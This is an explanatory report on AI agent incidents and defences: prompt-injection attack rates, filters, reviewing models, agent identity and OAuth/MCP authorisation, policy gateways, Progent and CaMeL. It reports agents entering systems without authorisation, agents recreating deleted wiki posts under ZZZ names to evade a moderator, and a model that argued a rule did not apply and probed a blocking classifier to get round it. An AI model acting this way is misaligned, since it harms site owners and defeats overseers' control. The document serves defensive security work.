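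Anthropic also reported that Claude entered three organisations' systems without authorisation during security tests (Demir, 2026, *Avustralya'da yapay zeka, kullanıcısını spor dersine kaydetmek için başka birini listeden sildi*). Sibenco, a consultancy, says that the Anthropic cases, the OpenAI case and one at Meta all arose in Irregular's test environment. If so, models from several developers got through the same gap in that environment, which suggests that the environment mattered more than any one model's training.

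The table sorts the incidents by cause.

| Incident | Misread instruction | Shortcut | Faulty configuration | What could have blocked the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Unclear | Unclear | A development agent could write to production | A credential limited to the development database |
| Gym | If Andrew only asked a question | If he asked to move up | Members could cancel each other's places | An ownership check on cancellations |
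| Medicare portal | No | Yes | The portal ran commands for an unknown visitor | Access control on the portal, or limits on the agent's outgoing requests |
| Hugging Face | No | Yes | "Isolated" agents shared a service with internet access | Isolation that did not depend on one service |
| Irregular | No | No | The internet connection was open | No connection |

Every case in the table involves a faulty configuration, partly by definition, because an action can only succeed if some system allows it. Faulty configuration is still the most useful cause to look for, since a company can fix it without first working out why the model acted as it did. In the gym and Medicare cases, however, the weak system belonged to someone else, so the agent's owner could only have restricted what the agent could reach.

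### How these incidents became public

On August 11, Axios called the gym case Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The public did not yet know that the model had entered the Medicare portal more than seven weeks earlier. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, at an address for public tip-offs, and agency staff found the message the next day. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

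In another case, which OpenAI did not volunteer, its agents made roughly 17,000 posts between May and July 2026 on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used the wiki's ordinary editing function. When a moderator began deleting the posts in alphabetical order, the agents responded by creating backup copies with names that began with ZZZ, according to Willison's timeline. The damage was a swamped website and a volunteer's lost time. OpenAI acknowledged the episode in September, after outside researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history, and promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that unnamed employees had told Reuters that executives pressured them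 to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents acted in unintended ways. It is searching about 50 petabytes of records for more, which costs over $500,000 a day. A water company whose agent changes the wrong supplier's record has no such search under way and little reason to publish what it finds. Public cases therefore come mostly from AI developers with unusually detailed logs, outsiders who notice something odd, and users like Lemkin who post about what happened to them, and nobody can calculate a failure rate for office agents from these cases.

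The reported details are also unreliable. OpenAI first told Services Australia by email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but 18 days later it said that the model had retrieved some. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident database with AI-generated text, describes Lemkin's data loss as permanent, although he reversed it. A count of irreversible incidents based on that database would wrongly include this one.

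### From software to equipment

All of these incidents happened in software, and none damaged industrial equipment. As of December 2026, they do not show whether a language-model agent with authorised access has ever caused physical damage in a plant.

However, the same causes can arise there. In Hofmann and colleagues' test, a model misread an instruction to reduce a motor's speed and raised it instead. The water company could repeat Replit's mistake if it gave an agent meant for a simulation the network address of a live pump controller.

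## Why can the model not be the main safeguard?

A better model might have prevented several of these incidents. It could have left Lemkin's database alone during the freeze. At the water company, it could ignore the thief's paragraph about bank details and answer the planner's question without changing the pressure. Developers have put a lot of work into this, and the newest models resist hostile text far better than those of a year ago. Whether a company can safely give even the best, up-to-date model whatever access it needs depends on how often the model fails, how many chances an attacker gets and how much damage one failure does.

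### Training, filters and reviewers

Developers can defend an agent during the model's training, before the model reads a text, and after it proposes an action.

Training teaches the model to rank instructions by source, usually with the developer's rules first, then the company's system prompt, then the user's request. Text that arrives through a tool, such as an email, should have no authority of its own. When instructions conflict in training, the model is rewarded for following the higher-ranked one. Microsoft also isolates untrusted text with a technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Such measures stop most emails that openly give orders, but they work less well against outside text than against a user who tries to override the rules. Cross (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that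 OpenAI's model scored 99.99% against direct attacks. If the 97.13% is the share of indirect attacks resisted, about one in 35 got through.

A filter is a separate, usually small, model that checks incoming text for injected instructions. It catches familiar attacks with little computation, but if it discards a suspicious document, it also discards the data the agent needed. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. Under one attack, an agent behind a filter called PromptGuard finished the user's real task only 16.19% of the time. Filters also block genuine messages. If one wrongly flags 1% of the water company's 2,000 emails a month, it holds back 20 of them.

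A reviewing model checks a proposed tool call and approves or blocks it. It can catch mistakes as well as attacks, because closing forty overdue work orders in one minute looks wrong whatever the cause. But the reviewing model needs the supplier's email to check whether anyone asked for new bank details, and reading that email exposes it to the same hostile text that misled the agent.

The Waterloo team's system, PIPETTE, builds a similar safeguard into the agent itself by training it to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. In a public test of everyday office tasks, ready-made attacks succeeded against the trained agent in less than 0.5% of attempts.

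### The argument against relying on them

According to SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved within the model, because instructions and data share one channel. Filters and reviewers have the same weakness if they are also models that read the attacker's text. So far, training has only made failures rarer, although in principle a model could learn to rank sources so well that the shared channel stops mattering.

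Training the model to refuse is also only a statistical defence. It makes a refusal likely for emails similar to those the developer has tried, but nobody can try them all, so testing can find weaknesses but cannot rule them out. If the purchasing system denies the agent's login the right to edit bank details, it does so however the thief words the email.

Attackers can retry and adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences, including specially trained models and filters. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while participants in a public contest collectively succeeded in all of them. The researchers still considered filters useful against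 unsophisticated attacks.

Those percentages are out of date because both the models and the defences have changed, but the lesson about testing has held up better. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models have "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses.

Training on more attacks does not always make a model's defence stronger, though. The Waterloo team retrained the same small model on the output of two attack tools. The version trained on 7,132 successful attacks was hijacked in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, against 11 for the version trained on 4,282. The researchers attributed this at least partly to the many rewordings of the same few tricks in the larger collection. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

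Finally, one successful attack may be enough to divert a payment or burst a water main. The water company can do more about this premise than the others because it can limit what a deceived model is able to do, even though it cannot change how the model reads text.

### The newest figures

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on tests and risks published with the model, gives unusually detailed results. One test used 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models, in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. Within 15 attempts, the success rate was 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

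Rankings change quickly. In late 2026, the security company Gray Swan, which had helped build that test, launched a public tracker of its own results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest prompt injection success rates, at 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. These figures may not be directly comparable with those in the Opus 5 card, because the set of attacks may have changed. Anthropic has also released newer models, including Mythos 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

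Failure rates vary much more across all models than among the leading ones. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A plant that runs an open-weight model on site to avoid depending on a cloud provider could therefore get an agent that is much easier to deceive.

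A model's resistance to attack also depends on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. These tests did not cover the water company's combination of emails, work orders and pump setpoints, so the company has no published figure for its own case.

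### What 200 attempts add up to

Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. It fails with probability 0.995, so if attempts are independent, 200 in a row fail with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker's chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If attempts are independent, earlier failures do not change the next attempt's chance of success. Real attempts are usually correlated, because a model that recognises one version of a trick tends to recognise the others, and some tasks are harder to attack than others. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed on one task in ten, and none succeed on the other nine. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but with 200 attempts per task, an attacker now succeeds at least once on only about 10% of tasks.

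The table compares published results with the results expected if attempts were independent, based on the success rate of one attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from Anthropic. For the coding and browser tests, the one-attempt figure is an average over all attempts.

| Model and test | Attempts | One attempt | All attempts, if independent | All attempts, measured |
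|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed scenarios | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, mixed scenarios | 15 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 5, coding with an input filter | 200 | 0.18% | 30% | 10% (4 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 31% | 9% (11 of 129) |

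Treating attempts as independent overstates the attacker's chances in every row, often by a factor of two or more. But companies don't benefit equally from correlation between attempts. In the example above, at least one of 200 attempts will almost certainly succeed against a company with one of the weak tasks, and the company couldn't tell this from the 0.5% average. An attacker who finds a wording that works can also reuse it.

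Detection lowers the attacker's chances further, provided somebody acts on the alarms. Suppose each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, and each failed attempt carries a 2% chance that someone notices and shuts the attacker out. The chance of success within 200 tries then falls from 63% to about 20%.

A rate limit slows an attacker down. If the agent may read only ten emails a month from unknown senders, the attacker's chance of success in the first month is about 5%, and 200 attempts take 20 months. The limit has to cover all unknown senders together, because an attacker can open new email accounts, so genuine new suppliers will sometimes have to wait. It does nothing against an attacker who sends one email to each of 200 companies. If the outcomes are independent, that attacker again has a 63% chance of at least one success, and each company sees only one attempt.

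### What a good model still adds

The published tests are harsher than most real attacks. Anthropic notes that its test attackers optimise directly against the scenarios and get many attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with each try. Models have also improved quickly. In the browser test, the success rate without added safeguards fell from 31.5% of attempts for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. With an input filter and a model that reviews actions, it fell to zero across all 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved.

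Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it doesn't establish that the risk is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, the result would be consistent with attackers succeeding in up to about 2.3% of such tasks, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also look for tasks outside the sample. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. A researcher's targeted attack then worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. In *FrontierBreach*, the security vendor PromptArmor claims to have successfully attacked models from every provider on realistic business tasks.

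The best argument for a capable model is that it can notice harm that nobody wrote a rule for. Suppose a planner asks the water company's agent to order six bearings for pump 4. The supplier is approved, and the price and quantity are normal, so every rule permits the order. But the agent reads in the maintenance notes that a crew scrapped pump 4 last month, so it asks whether the planner meant pump 14.

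The same flexibility lets a model reason its way around a restriction even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic describes a near-final version of Opus 5 that fetched a web page with a command-line tool despite instructions not to. In its reasoning text, the model mentioned the rule and then argued that it did not apply. After a classifier wrongly blocked an earlier version, that version ran the classifier locally to find out what had triggered the block and work around it. Attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, but a busy agent may produce thousands of outputs a day.

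### Where judgement belongs in the design

The water company can decide how much to rely on the model for each action. Suppose the agent reads 50 hostile emails a year and each has an independent 0.2% chance of success, the one-attempt figure for Opus 5. The chance of at least one success is then about 10% a year, or 63% over ten years. The company may accept that risk for a delivery date, because a phone call to the supplier can correct the error. It probably should not accept it for bank details or a pump setpoint, and even a model ten times as resistant would leave about a 1% chance every year.

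Actions of that kind need a limit that holds even when the model is completely deceived, such as a credential that lacks permission to make the change or ordinary code that blocks it. The model's training and the input filter still help by reducing how often that limit is needed. Filter alarms can also reveal an attacker during early, failed attempts, as long as the company does not tell the sender why it rejected a message.

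A reviewing model should only be able to make the system stricter. It can block an action that the rules allow or send it to a person, but it should not be able to approve one that the rules forbid. If an attacker deceives the reviewer, the company loses one layer of protection, but the fixed limits stay in place. If the reviewer is too cautious, it delays some legitimate actions, such as orders for bearings.

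## Whose authority does an agent use, and how is it limited?

A credential's limits hold even when the model is deceived, so the water company has to decide which credential the agent uses. Choosing one is harder than for an employee, because the agent works for several people and sometimes runs when nobody has asked it to. It can borrow the login of whoever is using it, share a service account (a login made for software) with other programs, or have its own identity and state whom it is acting for.

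### Three ways to give an agent its rights

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's login. The employee types a password into the agent's settings, or starts the agent on a laptop where they are already logged in. The agent can then do everything the employee can do, and the logs show the employee's name beside the agent's actions. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that this has quickly become common. It is a particular problem for financial transactions, where a company may later have to prove who did what. If a clerk denies changing a record, the log does not show whether the clerk or the agent changed it.

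*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical team with a tight deadline that connects a purchasing agent through an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders beyond the agent's authority and contracts renewed at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes automatically. If other programs use the same account, the log may not show that the agent was responsible.

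An agent with its own identity has its own key, and its requests can also carry the identity of the person who asked. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends including both identities when the agent does a task for one person. He says an agent working for the whole business, such as one that sorts support tickets, should use only its own identity, and he would rule out borrowed logins. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies also want each agent to have unique keys or certificates.

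| Arrangement | What the agent can do | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Everything the employee can do | "Clerk changed supplier 118" |
| Shared service account | Everything the account permits, for whichever program | "Purchasing service changed supplier 118" |
| Own identity, on a person's behalf | Only what both the agent and the person may do | "Writing agent, for clerk, changed supplier 118" |

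When a form from a reading agent starts the water company's writing agent, no employee is involved, so the writing agent runs under its own identity and may change only a delivery date or an inspection date. Bradshaw would add a named sponsor, an employee who is responsible for what the agent does. When a clerk gives the writing agent a job, it acts on the clerk's behalf.

### The intersection rule

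An agent acting for someone should have only the rights that the user, the agent and the task all share:

effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's rights

Suppose a clerk pastes a supplier's letter into a chat with the writing agent and asks it to update the supplier's contact details. The thief forged the letter, which also gives a new bank account. The model is deceived and tries to save both. Finance staff are the only employees allowed to edit bank details, but the agent is also allowed to because it sometimes does so for the finance manager.

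| Right, for supplier 118 | Clerk | Agent | Task: update contact details | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit bank details | No | Yes | No | **No** |
| Raise a purchase order | Yes | Yes | No | **No** |
| Approve an invoice | Yes | No | No | **No** |

The purchasing system saves the new contact details and refuses the bank account. If it had checked only the agent's rights, the agent would have been a confused deputy.

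The task's limit matters more when the user has broad rights. If the finance manager pastes in the same letter with the same request, the manager and the agent both have the right to edit bank details, and only the task's limit stops the change. The next table shows what happens to the bank details under each arrangement, assuming the shared account may edit them.

| Who asks for the contact update | Borrowed login | Shared account | Own identity, without task limits | Own identity, with task limits |
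|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Blocked | Changed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Finance manager | Changed | Changed | Changed | Blocked |

A task limit helps only if the attacker cannot influence it. If the model read the letter before deciding which rights the job required, the thief's paragraph could widen them. Ordinary code should therefore set the limit before the agent opens the letter, for example when the clerk picks "update contact details" from a menu. This makes the agent less flexible, because somebody has to write the list of tasks and an unusual request may fit none of them.

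The company can also require one permission to propose a change and another to apply it, as Thakker advises for agents that manage IT infrastructure. The agent could then prepare new bank details for the finance manager but not save them.

### One request, from login to record

To put the rule into practice, the purchasing system has to learn from each request who is asking, through which agent and for what. Most companies would use OAuth, a family of standards that lets one program act in another on a person's behalf without the person's password. The program presents a token, a piece of data from an authorisation server that states what the holder may do. The clerk's request could go through these steps:

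1. The clerk logs in to the company's identity provider, the service that checks employees' logins. The chat program receives a token that identifies the clerk.
2. The agent's software proves its own identity with its own key. Inside a company, it can do so with SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a registry of approved agents and refusing any agent or key that is missing from it.
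3. The software sends both proofs to the authorisation server and receives a new token in return. OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, defines this swap. The new token can name both the clerk and the agent acting for the clerk, as ABT Labs explains.
4. The server narrows the token's scope, the list of what it permits. Traditional scopes are broad labels such as "edit suppliers", which would cover every supplier. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can describe one specific operation, such as editing the contact details of supplier 118. The server also marks the token as valid only at the purchasing system.
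5. The server binds the token to a private key that only the agent's software holds. Without this step, it would be a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. With a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), the software signs each request with the key, so somebody who finds the token in a log file cannot use it.
6. The server gives the token a short life, say five minutes.
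7. The purchasing system checks the token at every call and looks up whether the clerk and the agent still have the right. If the company withdrew the clerk's access two minutes ago, the token has not yet expired, and only the lookup reveals the change.

The model takes no part in any of this. Ordinary code around it holds the keys and tokens, which never enter its context.

### How long a credential should last

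A credential stolen at a random moment in its life stays usable for half of that life on average, which is two and a half minutes for a five-minute token and 45 days for a key replaced every 90 days. Even two and a half minutes leaves time for damage, since a program that makes one call a second can make 150 calls in that time. A narrow scope limits what those calls can change.

Many systems issue a refresh token along with a short-lived access token, so that software can get new access tokens without another login. Companies sometimes store the two together without noticing that this cancels the benefit of short-lived tokens. A thief can take both, so Thakker considers a refresh token stored this way effectively a long-lived secret. Some older services accept only a fixed key that never expires. For these, he recommends a proxy, a separate program that adds the key to each request after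 the request leaves the agent, so the agent can use the key without being able to leak it.

An agent's identity can also remain after the agent is retired. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, lists these orphaned identities as a risk, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Kantara also describes "identity drift", in which an agent gains capabilities while its level of trust stays the same. The water company would have this problem if it gave web search to an agent it had approved only for reading work orders.

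An organization can't retire an agent it doesn't know exists. In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, Pankit Desai of the security company Sequretek points out that a developer can create, change or delete an agent inside an application without involving the organization's central identity system. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running.

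### When one agent calls another

The delegated request above involves only one agent. Suppose instead that the clerk asks a scheduling agent, which passes part of the job to a purchasing agent. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post from the access-control vendor Permit.io, the last system in such a chain often receives only the last agent's credential. The clerk's rights then no longer limit the request, and the purchasing agent can do whatever its own rights allow.

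RFC 8693 lets a token list the earlier agents in a chain, but the receiving system must base its decision only on the person and the current agent. Transaction Tokens, a specification in development, is meant to carry the original limits along the whole chain and narrow them as each agent delegates. The water company could avoid the problem for now by allowing only one agent between a person and a record. If it needs two, each handover can go back to the authorisation server, which issues a new token with the same rights or fewer. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend that an agent never start an unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

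### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so the protocol's rules affect how much of this design a company can buy ready-made. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads of MCP's software kits a month. MCP 2026-07-28, named after its release date, is the current version.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth. The client is the program on the agent's side, the MCP server offers the tools, and an authorisation server issues the tokens. If the client first calls a protected server without a token, the server rejects the request and directs the client to the authorisation server. The client opens a login page in the user's browser and specifies which MCP server it needs to access. Once the user agrees, the client receives a token, which it must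 send with every later request. The MCP server must check that the token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token.

If the operator of a dishonest MCP server tries the clerk's token at another server, that server's own check should reject it. For the same reason, an MCP server in front of the purchasing system needs a separate credential for that system. If that credential is a shared service account, the purchasing log no longer shows the clerk's name and the purchasing system can no longer check the clerk's rights. A second token exchange, between the MCP server and the purchasing system, would preserve both.

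The July version tightened some rules for clients, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A client must not reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another. When a login response names the server that sent it, the client must compare that name with the one it recorded at the start. Both rules make it harder for an attacker to pass off one authorisation server as another.

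Authorisation in MCP remains optional, however, and the rules cover only servers reached over the web. A server that runs on the employee's own machine and communicates through standard input and output takes its credentials from its environment, often as a fixed key in a settings file. Clients send bearer tokens, so a company that wants to bind those tokens to a key has to add this itself.

The way MCP handles refusals can also weaken a task limit. When a token's scope is too narrow, the server should reply with the scope the request needs. A client acting for a user should then request that scope, along with every scope it has requested before. In the forged-letter case, if the server refused the edit to the bank details, the client could therefore request a token that permits it. The finance manager might see a consent page and click "allow". Over a working day, one token can also accumulate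 the rights of several tasks.

The water company can prevent this at the authorisation server, whose internal workings the specification does not prescribe. For each task, the company can start a new authorisation and set a maximum scope that no later request can exceed. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes Enterprise-Managed Authorization, a June 2026 addition that lets a company's identity provider grant access to approved servers centrally. This could let the company make more of these decisions itself and leave fewer to employees.

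### NIST's ten tenets

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to show how existing identity standards can work for agents. NIST received more than 600 responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts such work (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*).

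Ten design tenets followed on October 27, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* groups what they ask for as follows:

- Every agent has an identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and a company can trace it to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
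- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, captures its actions.

The tenets work together. To stop a confused deputy, for example, NIST calls for delegation, least privilege, keeping policy separate from the agent, and deterministic access decisions. The intersection rule also depends on all four.

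NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and its August post identifies some of the gaps. Companies can give agents separate identities internally with SPIFFE and OAuth. This is much harder for consumers' agents, which a business may be unable to tell from the consumers themselves. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is in the early stages of work on this problem. Short-lived tokens with a narrow scope are available now, although many organisations still grant broad, standing access. Delegation through a chain of agents depends on specifications that are still emerging. NIST says that standards for human involvement may not exist at all, and warns that people who receive too many approval requests approve them without thinking.

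The water company could therefore meet much of the first two demands with existing products if it avoids long chains of agents. It will get less help with its suppliers' agents. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project does not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. The tenets are not binding. The NCCoE plans to test them with commercial products in its laboratory and publish a practice guide with worked implementations.

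### Controllers that cannot check a login

The steps so far work only if the token can be read where the command arrives. A pump controller that accepts basic Modbus commands cannot read one, so something in front of it has to check the token.

Suppose the water company puts a gateway, a small computer running ordinary code, between the agent and its six pump controllers. A planner asks the agent to lower the pressure at pump 4. The agent's software sends the gateway a request with the pump, the new setpoint and a token that identifies the planner and the agent. The gateway checks the token and works out the intersection of the planner's permissions, the agent's permissions and the task's scope. The planner may adjust pumps 4 to 6, the agent may adjust all six, and the task covers only pump 4, so the gateway accepts a change to pump 4 alone. It then looks up the controller's address in its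 own table, writes the value over Modbus and logs the command with the names of the planner and the agent.

The agent never supplies a network address or a raw Modbus message. If it did, a request labelled "pump 4" might contain a command for pump 2. The network also has to block every other route to the controllers, because the gateway checks only the commands that pass through it. Controllers that use OPC UA with authentication switched on can verify that a command comes from the gateway, but they cannot identify the planner or agent that requested it.

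Thakker's warnings about credential proxies in offices also apply here. A proxy that adds its authority to any request it receives is a confused deputy. A proxy on the same computer as the agent gives little protection, because whoever takes over that computer gets both. Thakker writes that a proxy "doesn't remove an agent's authority. It concentrates it." Whoever controls the water company's gateway controls all six pumps, so the gateway needs more protection than the agent does.

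### What a correct identity still allows

Narrow rights help less if the agent can find other credentials. NIST's August post warns that even a strictly limited agent may find and use a forgotten credential, much as OpenAI's agents did with the exposed key at the Victorian Department of Health. The water company should therefore remove old keys and saved passwords from every machine and folder the agent can read.

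A deceived agent can also misuse the rights it properly has. Suppose the finance manager believes the forged letter and asks the agent to update the supplier's bank details. The manager, the agent and the task all have the necessary right, so the change goes through. The log names the manager and the agent, which will help an investigator later but does not stop the payment. The change also goes through if the letter reaches the agent during a genuine update of the supplier's bank details and deceives only the model, which then enters the thief's account number.

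Even a permission that looks harmless can enable fraud. In the clerk's case, the purchasing system refused the new bank account but saved the new contact details, including a phone number. If the thief writes again a month later to ask for a change of bank account, a careful employee will call the number on record to confirm it and reach the thief instead of the supplier. For such calls, the company needs a number from the original contract, stored where neither the clerk nor the agent can edit it.

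## Can ordinary code decide which actions go through?

When the finance manager believed the forged letter, the purchasing system checked who was asking and what kind of change they wanted, but not where the new account number came from. Ordinary code can keep track of the fact that the number came from an outsider's letter without interpreting the letter.

### The reference monitor

The standard model for such a check is the reference monitor, which dates from US military computing research in the early 1970s. It is code that sits between programs and everything they might change. Every action has to pass through it, the programs it controls cannot alter it, and it is small enough for people to verify completely.

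Security engineers call the first of these conditions complete mediation. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder and stresses that the check applies to every attempt, not only the first. The customer-support agent that reused a stored "allow" from start-up broke this rule. The design proposed in the paper lets one component learn from experience what data to share, but puts a fixed, rule-based firewall behind it in case it learns the wrong thing.

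A reference monitor can control a language model, but the model cannot serve as the monitor, because the text it reads can change what it does and nobody can verify its billions of parameters line by line.

### The policy gateway

For an agent, the reference monitor takes the form of a policy gateway, ordinary code outside the model through which every tool call must pass. The model proposes a typed action, which means a tool name with a fixed set of arguments, each of a fixed kind. An order for bearings might look like this:

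`raise_order(supplier=118, part="bearing", quantity=6, total=540)`

The water company's gateway could handle it in five steps:

1. It checks the form. The tool exists, the quantity is a whole number, and there are no extra arguments.
2. It checks the identities and rights of the person and the agent, as described above.
3. It checks the context. The gateway looks up for itself whether supplier 118 is approved and whether an open work order needs the part, because the model might be wrong about either.
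4. It checks the limits, say $2,000 for one order and $5,000 for all of the agent's orders in a day.
5. It makes the call itself, with a credential that the agent never holds, and logs the result.

If any check fails, the gateway rejects the call and returns the reason. The gateway must execute exactly the call it checked, or the agent could get one order approved and send another.

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gateway for security teams at financial institutions. Every request must carry a typed record of the user, role, permitted tools and expiry time, or it fails. Components can narrow the record when they pass it on but can't broaden it. A plain-language company profile helps the model write reports but can't grant permissions.

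The paper offers a design and a test plan, but no results from production. It acknowledges that a call can have valid arguments and still act on something an attacker wrote, a gap the design leaves to filters and human review. Three research systems from 2025, Progent, CaMeL and FIDES, are attempts to narrow that gap with code.

### Progent: rules written for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) expresses an agent's permissions as rules about tool calls. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, for example "allow a Slack message when the recipient is Alice". The code checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither.

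Because different tasks need different rules, a language model writes the first set from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes allowing the tools needed for that. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the code blocks the call and the agent finishes the summary.

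An attacker who deceived the model that writes the rules could try to get a new permission added. Progent therefore compares each proposed set of rules with the old one, using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, a change from P to P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Narrowings take effect automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, so a deceived model cannot quietly give the agent new powers.

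Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that most of this research uses. It simulates an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack, with 97 ordinary user tasks and 36 attacker tasks. Researchers plant the attacker tasks in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads, then measure how many user tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

With GPT-4o as the model, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against the unprotected agent and 1.0% of the time with Progent. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules reduced the ASB rate to 0%.

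The 1.0% result mainly shows that GPT-4o wrote sensible rules. The solver's verdict blocked nothing in that run, because the system automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. When the team kept the first set of rules fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a security-conscious person reviewed the first set and every expansion. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to read. The paper reports no figures for added delay or computation.

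*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand and that Progent's updates depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver resolves the second objection only if the company denies expansions or has somebody competent review them.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, prevents outside text from determining which actions an agent takes. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model sees only the user's trusted request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls in order. A second, quarantined model reads emails and other untrusted text, but has no tools and can only return values such as a name or a date. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the calls.

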